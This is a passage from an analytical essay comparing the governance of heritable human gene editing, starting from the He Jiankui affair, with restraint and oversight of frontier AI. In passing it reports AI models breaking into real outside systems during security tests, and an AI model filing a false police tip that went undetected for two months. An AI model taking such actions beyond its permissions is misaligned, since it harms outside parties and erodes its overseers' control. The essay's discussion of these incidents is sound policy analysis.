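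The criminal offence matters most for anyone thinking of copying He. It applies with or without a medical licence, and prosecutors need not show that a child was harmed. Li's *The Criminal Law Regulatory Logic and Future Pathways of Gene Editing Technology* (2026) treats the affair as a turning point, because China had previously relied largely on administrative rules and ethical guidelines. The new criminal law article does not define what makes a case serious. He's three-year sentence would be the maximum in the lower band, so a repeat offender could expect at least three years, and perhaps more than six.

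The other texts are less strict. Raposo and Liu, in *A bio-civil code for China*, welcomed the Civil Code's articles on medical research but criticized their "blurred content". The measures of February 2023 do not name companies in their open-ended list of the bodies they cover, which is odd given that He owned six. The trial measures issued later that year do name companies, and they also cover artificial intelligence. They require a second ethics review of riskier projects, as Jiang (2023) explains in *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*. These projects include laboratory research that alters the DNA of human embryos.

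The 2024 guidelines call clinical research on germline editing "irresponsible and not allowed", as translated in Caixin's *China Explicitly Bans Editing DNA of Human Reproductive Cells* (2024). They allow reconsideration only after researchers have resolved the safety and efficacy questions, society has reached a broad consensus and strict regulation is in place. These conditions repeat those of the 2015 statement almost word for word. Chinese officials thus adopted the demand for consensus that the American committee had left off its list in 2017.

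The State Council's regulation probably gives that ban some force, since it punishes clinical research that "relevant provisions issued by the state" prohibit, and it expressly counts implanting a modified embryo as clinical research. It also addresses two weaknesses that He had exploited. A hospital must file each study with the national health authority within five working days of passing review, and the authority must have experts evaluate the study and can stop it. In 2018 no official had examined He's registry entry. Local health departments must also publish a telephone number and an email address for reports of wrongdoing, protect people who use them and reward accurate tips. But a study can still begin without the authority's approval once the hospital's own committees have passed it.

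### How well restraint has held

Eight years after the announcement in Hong Kong, no births of gene-edited babies are publicly known other than the three from He Jiankui's trial. This is stronger evidence of restraint than it would be if the technology were rare or expensive, because many laboratories can edit embryos and many clinics can transfer them. But it isn't proof, since He's trial ran for almost a year and a half before a reporter exposed it, and a more careful team might never enter its work in a public registry.

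Voluntary agreements are also not the only reason for doctors to avoid heritable editing. A 2020 survey, cited in the Center for Genetics and Society's *We need a temporary moratorium on using gene editing to create babies*, found that more than 70 countries prohibit it. Lander and colleagues had counted about 30, but from an older survey of far fewer countries. Editing embryos is still unsafe, and most couples have better options.

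In 2025 at least three American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, said they were working towards embryo editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. No federal statute makes heritable editing a crime in the United States, but since 2015 Congress has used a yearly spending law to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive had looked at working in other countries, including the United Arab Emirates. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, said the company would establish safety first and publish its results. Unlike He, these companies have announced their aims in advance, so critics can respond before anyone is pregnant, but they also have investors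 who may want a product.

Three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium in May 2025, twice as long as Lander's group had suggested. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, 2026) repeated the call in August 2026, citing a lack of medical need, unproven safety and unresolved questions of ethics and governance. Companies that sell somatic treatments have their own reason to support a halt, since another scandal could damage their field, but that does not make the argument wrong. Neither call binds start-ups that did not sign it.

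The safety argument for a moratorium may weaken with time. In June 2026 researchers reported results from base editing in human embryos. Base editing chemically converts one DNA letter into another without cutting both strands, so it largely avoids the imprecise repair that left Lulu and Nana with unplanned changes. It can still alter neighbouring letters or produce mosaicism. None of the moratorium proposals would stop this research, as long as no one starts a pregnancy. If it succeeds, the case for waiting will depend more on medical need and public consent.

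### The death in Shanghai

In July 2026, the journal *Science* and Retraction Watch, a site that tracks problems in published research, revealed that a six-year-old girl had died after an experimental gene-editing treatment in Shanghai in March 2025 (The Straits Times, *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire*, 2026). The doctors were using somatic editing to treat the girl's own nervous system, not altering an embryo. The case is therefore relevant to how well Chinese hospitals police risky research, but not to whether the ban on edited babies works.

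The girl had Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare disorder of brain development with no effective treatment. Her condition was not life-threatening, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026). City investigators published their findings in November, and CCTV News' *Shanghai Publishes Findings on the Medical School Gene-Editing Case* (2026) carried the full text. Her family had approached a researcher in 2023 for a custom therapy. The ethics committee at Xinhua Hospital asked for more evidence on toxicity, did not receive it, and approved the trial anyway in January 2025. A safety study in monkeys, finished in February, showed warning signs, but the laboratory team did not pass the results promptly to the doctor in charge. The consent form mentioned serious complications but did not stress that the child could die. She received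 the injection on 24 March and died a week later of damage to her small blood vessels, a complication of the therapy.

The family had paid 5.3 million yuan towards the research and given team members cash and gifts worth about another million yuan. *Nature* published the team's paper in February 2026, almost a year after the death. The paper mentioned neither the death nor the monkey results. The investigators found no fabricated data.

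Shanghai dismissed two researchers and barred them from government science projects for five years. It demoted or disciplined six other people, and local health authorities penalised two hospitals. The findings mention no criminal charge. *Science* had also prompted wider scrutiny, and two more deaths came to light in trials of therapies from HuidaGene Therapeutics and RiboX Therapeutics, according to The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026). Doctors at major Chinese hospitals can test some new therapies after local review, without the national drug regulator's approval.

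He's ethics approval was probably forged, but the genuine approval in Shanghai protected the patient no better. In both cases, reporters rather than the responsible institutions alerted the public. The girl was treated more than a year before the State Council's regulation took effect, so her case is not a fair test of the new penalties. The regulation now forbids hospitals from charging participants and requires them to report severe reactions to the national health authority within five working days of the committee's decision on whether the trial can continue. But the hospital's own committees still decide whether a trial can start, and the regulation does not expressly require anyone to tell the public that a participant has died.

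## What writers on AI draw from the case, and how far the comparison holds

Few writers on AI discuss the He Jiankui affair at length. Most give it a sentence or mention edited babies without naming him, and two biologists wrote the fullest account in a book about AI. Writers on AI also draw opposite lessons from the affair, with some pointing to He, who broke the agreement, and others to the many laboratories that could have followed him and did not.

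### Edited babies as a precedent for restraint

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) argued against the common assumption that nobody can slow a valuable technology. She listed technologies that societies have held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. She considered the genetic manipulation of humans a notable example because countries barely pursue it, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. She mentioned He Jiankui only as "someone" who used CRISPR on babies in China "but was imprisoned for it", evidently taking his imprisonment as a sign that the norm has force.

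She also objects to calling a rule worthless because it will not stop every dangerous project. On her view, three births in eight years breached the rule on embryo editing but hardly mean it has collapsed. Her comparison with AI is weaker on economics, since few couples need embryo editing and laboratories have given up little by waiting.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It argued that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies, and a footnote gave human germline modification as one of four examples, though the letter did not name He.

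In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, included "the bioengineering of humans" in a similar list of things that governments have limited. He qualified this in a footnote, writing that armies have not bred genetically engineered soldiers because they chose not to, and that the record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want "isn't great". Restraint over embryo editing is therefore good evidence that people can leave a technology alone when most of them have little wish to use it, but much weaker evidence about AI, which many companies and governments badly want.

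### What statements can do

In a chapter for a volume on AI in science, Baltimore and Lovell-Badge admit that the 2015 statement "had failed to stop a rogue scientist". They know of no attempt at heritable editing since He's, but do not claim that the summit statements explain this. They still recommend guiding principles for the use of AI in research, though they concede that stricter governance may be necessary.

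The affair supports this modest recommendation. The 2015 conditions gave Baltimore a standard for judging He's work, and China later wrote them into its guidelines. But the chapter is a case study of the genome-editing summits and discusses AI only in its closing lines, where it recommends principles for AI in research. It does not discuss how to hold competing companies to their promises.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now leads Microsoft's AI work, has more faith in scientists. Biopolitical Times' *AI, Biotech, and the Race to Control the Future*, a review of Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave*, quotes a passage that calls the law on germline editing patchy and the collaboration of front-line scientists "more effective to date". The book's evidence is the 2019 call for a moratorium by Lander and colleagues. They wrote it because the earlier agreement had proved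 inadequate, so it is an odd choice.

Three Chinese bioethicists, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, draw a direct lesson for AI from the He case. They list medical AI among the technologies that need careful scrutiny. They want the regulatory system to restrain outliers like He, because a general sense of duty among scientists will not.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

*The Coming Wave* also urges a return to the "spirit — and letter — of Asilomar". The Future of Life Institute had already tried this in January 2017, when it held an invitation-only conference at the same Californian venue. Participants produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) mention He only in passing, but they argue that the AI conference repeated a fault of the 1975 Asilomar meeting by letting the people who develop a technology decide what counts as a risk,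 so that the public can only react.

The order of events also differed. The biologists stopped their experiments before meeting to write rules. The AI researchers wrote their principles first, and the institute called for a pause six years later, when companies already had products to sell.

Blue and Hogan describe a follow-up meeting in 2000, attended by many of the original organisers, which concluded that the Asilomar model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become too polarised for consensus, and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. By that reasoning, the model suits frontier AI developers even less.

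On the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, J. Benjamin Hurlbut made a broader criticism in *Taking responsibility* (2025). He argued that the meeting's legacy is its approach to self-regulation, which can win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a time but eventually breeds distrust. Scientific American's *Should We Alter the Human Genome?* had made a similar point after He's experiment: "No institution in a democratic society governs itself".

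Asilomar's defenders can answer that it worked, since researchers largely kept to the limits they had set. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) suggests that they did so partly because they had taken on responsibility by declaring their restraint in front of witnesses. AI companies also make their safety promises in public, but a public promise binds a company only if someone can penalize the company for breaking it. The National Institutes of Health could penalize the biologists because it funded such research and made following its guidelines a condition of the money.

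Two other writers take lessons from genetics that have little to do with He. The sociologist Alondra Nelson (2025), in *An ELSI for AI*, starts from recent harms, such as a lawsuit by parents who say ChatGPT contributed to their son's suicide. ELSI stands for ethical, legal and social implications, and the Human Genome Project set aside money to study those of genetics. Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025) summarises what Nelson wants for AI: ethics research built into the work, steady funding, community engagement and rigorous evidence. It adds that the public will find AI harder to influence than genomics, because private companies control it and make many important choices in mathematical form. Genetics already had an ELSI programme for more than two decades when He began his trial, so such programmes are probably better at informing rules than at enforcing them.

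Alta Charo, who questioned He Jiankui over dinner in Hong Kong, does not mention him on the Microsoft podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* (Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz). She explains that the United States regulates "the things that use genome editing", not the technique itself. Daniel Kluttz, who oversees sensitive uses of AI at Microsoft, welcomes the parallel with AI.

Charo's approach fits He's offence well, since the same edit was acceptable in a lab dish but forbidden in a pregnancy. It fits AI less well because a model can do damage before anyone puts it to use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests.

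### Two ways restraint can fail

An agreement can fail because so many people are able to break it that one eventually does, or because a few rivals each fear falling behind the others. Two invented examples show how similar the odds of failure can look in the two cases. Both assume that each laboratory or company decides independently.

Suppose 300 laboratories could make a gene-edited baby, and each has a 1 per cent chance of trying. The chance that none tries is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent, so the chance that at least one tries is about 95 per cent. Now suppose five AI companies have promised to stop at some dangerous point, but pressure from rivals gives each a 50 per cent chance of carrying on. The same calculation gives a chance of about 97 per cent that at least one carries on.

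The totals are nearly equal, but on average only 3 of the 300 laboratories break the agreement, compared with half of the companies. Better ethics training might halve each laboratory's temptation, yet the chance of at least one attempt would still be about 78 per cent, so someone has to watch for violations and punish them, whereas the companies need a reason to trust one another. If a credible agreement cut each company's chance of carrying on to 5 per cent, the chance that any did so would fall to about 23 per cent. These calculations also assume that the companies decide independently, which is a poor assumption when they watch each other closely. If all five always made the same choice, the chance that any carried on without such an agreement would be 50 per cent instead of 97.

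He Jiankui was one defector among many who held back, and he is not known to have had a close rival.

AI looks more like a race between rivals. The 2023 letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures but did not lead to a pause. Max Tegmark, who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from stopping. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) likewise describes companies that know their systems could be highly dangerous but cannot stop racing.

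Companies have since changed their promises for the same reason. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that unilateral pledge in February 2026, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that such promises made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. But in November 2026 Anthropic told Axios that it might still slow down or hold back, and OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

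The race may be easier to avoid than it looks. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, imagines two countries deciding whether to rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Each believes that the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. If the rival is rushing, rushing too lowers the risk from 60 to 50 per cent. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent, which may be too much to risk for the sake of winning.

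Each side's best choice thus depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting no matter what the other does. Carlsmith concedes that the reasoning fails if one side does not believe in the danger, because that side will rush anyway.

AI companies that want to slow down together face an antitrust problem that biologists did not. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

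### Profit and the number of developers

Money is the most obvious difference between the two fields. Aguirre thinks AI companies are competing for a significant share of the world's $100 trillion in yearly output, while the embryo-editing start-up Preventive has raised about $30 million. Grace's best answer to this financial incentive is that an AI likely to destroy its makers would be worth nothing to them, so self-interest should be enough to stop them from building it. She accepts that they might misjudge the danger, or might gamble if the harm came late enough. He Jiankui badly misjudged his own interests, and a company with investors to satisfy could do the same.

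The small number of frontier AI developers should make restraint easier. A handful of companies can negotiate with one another, whereas nobody could easily list every laboratory able to edit an embryo. The companies also depend on very few suppliers. Aguirre points out that only one firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, makes most of the chips.

But the number of developers may grow. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years if the leader stopped. Ho and colleagues later estimated, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which would shorten the wait to about 15 months. Carlsmith notes that progress might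 slow during a pause. If it did not, AI would come to resemble embryo editing in having many possible defectors, and the leaders would still be rivals.

### What counts as a breach, and who would notice

Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is a single, recognisable act. AI has no obvious equivalent, though exceeding a limit on computing power comes close. Aguirre proposes a cap of 10^27 arithmetical operations for training a model, which is easier to check than the "broad societal consensus" of the 2015 statement. However, Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Aguirre's cap would have stopped none of these models. He had foreseen that better algorithms might require a lower limit, but a limit that keeps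 changing is harder to defend than a ban on starting pregnancies with edited embryos.

Detection should be easier with AI, because a large data centre is much harder to hide than He's trial was. But outsiders are less likely to see how a model behaves inside a company. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to press reports that October. Anthropic did make the incident public itself, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

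California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A false tip that ended up marked as spam probably would not count as critical under either law.

Much therefore depends on employees being willing to speak. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company told the Associated Press that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was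 the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that he replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, but the researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had chilled open disagreement on safety. Matthew Porteus had not known whom to tell about He's plans. AI researchers have more places to take a concern, but they may risk their jobs by using them. SB 53 protects whistleblowers mainly when they go to public authorities or to colleagues with the power to act, so it might not cover a conversation with an outside evaluator.

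### Harm and punishment

He's experiment put three children, and perhaps their descendants, at risk. People who fear losing control of AI think that a single breach could endanger everyone. If they are right, self-governance in AI would have to prevent breaches more reliably than it has in embryo editing.

Carlsmith replies that even temporary restraint can be worthwhile. He assumes that a person has a 0.75 per cent chance of dying in any year, that civilisation has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of some other catastrophe, and that safe superintelligence would remove both dangers. On these assumptions, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects safety research to achieve this for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades. The calculation also assumes that everyone pauses. If only the careful developers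 stopped, they might lose their lead without making anyone safer.

The penalties also differ widely. China can now imprison someone for up to seven years for implanting an edited embryo. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any developer it covers. In Congress, three major proposals would let the federal government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

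Weak penalties can be strengthened later. In May 2024, after 16 technology companies had agreed to a set of safety commitments in Seoul, the Center for AI Safety argued in *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* that promises were not enough. Peter Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, sees such promises as a normal step towards law, because they show legislators which rules are workable. California's SB 53 is evidence for Wildeford's view, since it made published safety frameworks compulsory after leading companies had begun to write them voluntarily. China tightened its rules on embryo editing only after He had broken the weaker ones, whereas California acted before any comparable AI scandal. But SB 53 lets each company decide much of what its framework contains, and a company can still weaken a promise to pause as long as it publishes the change.
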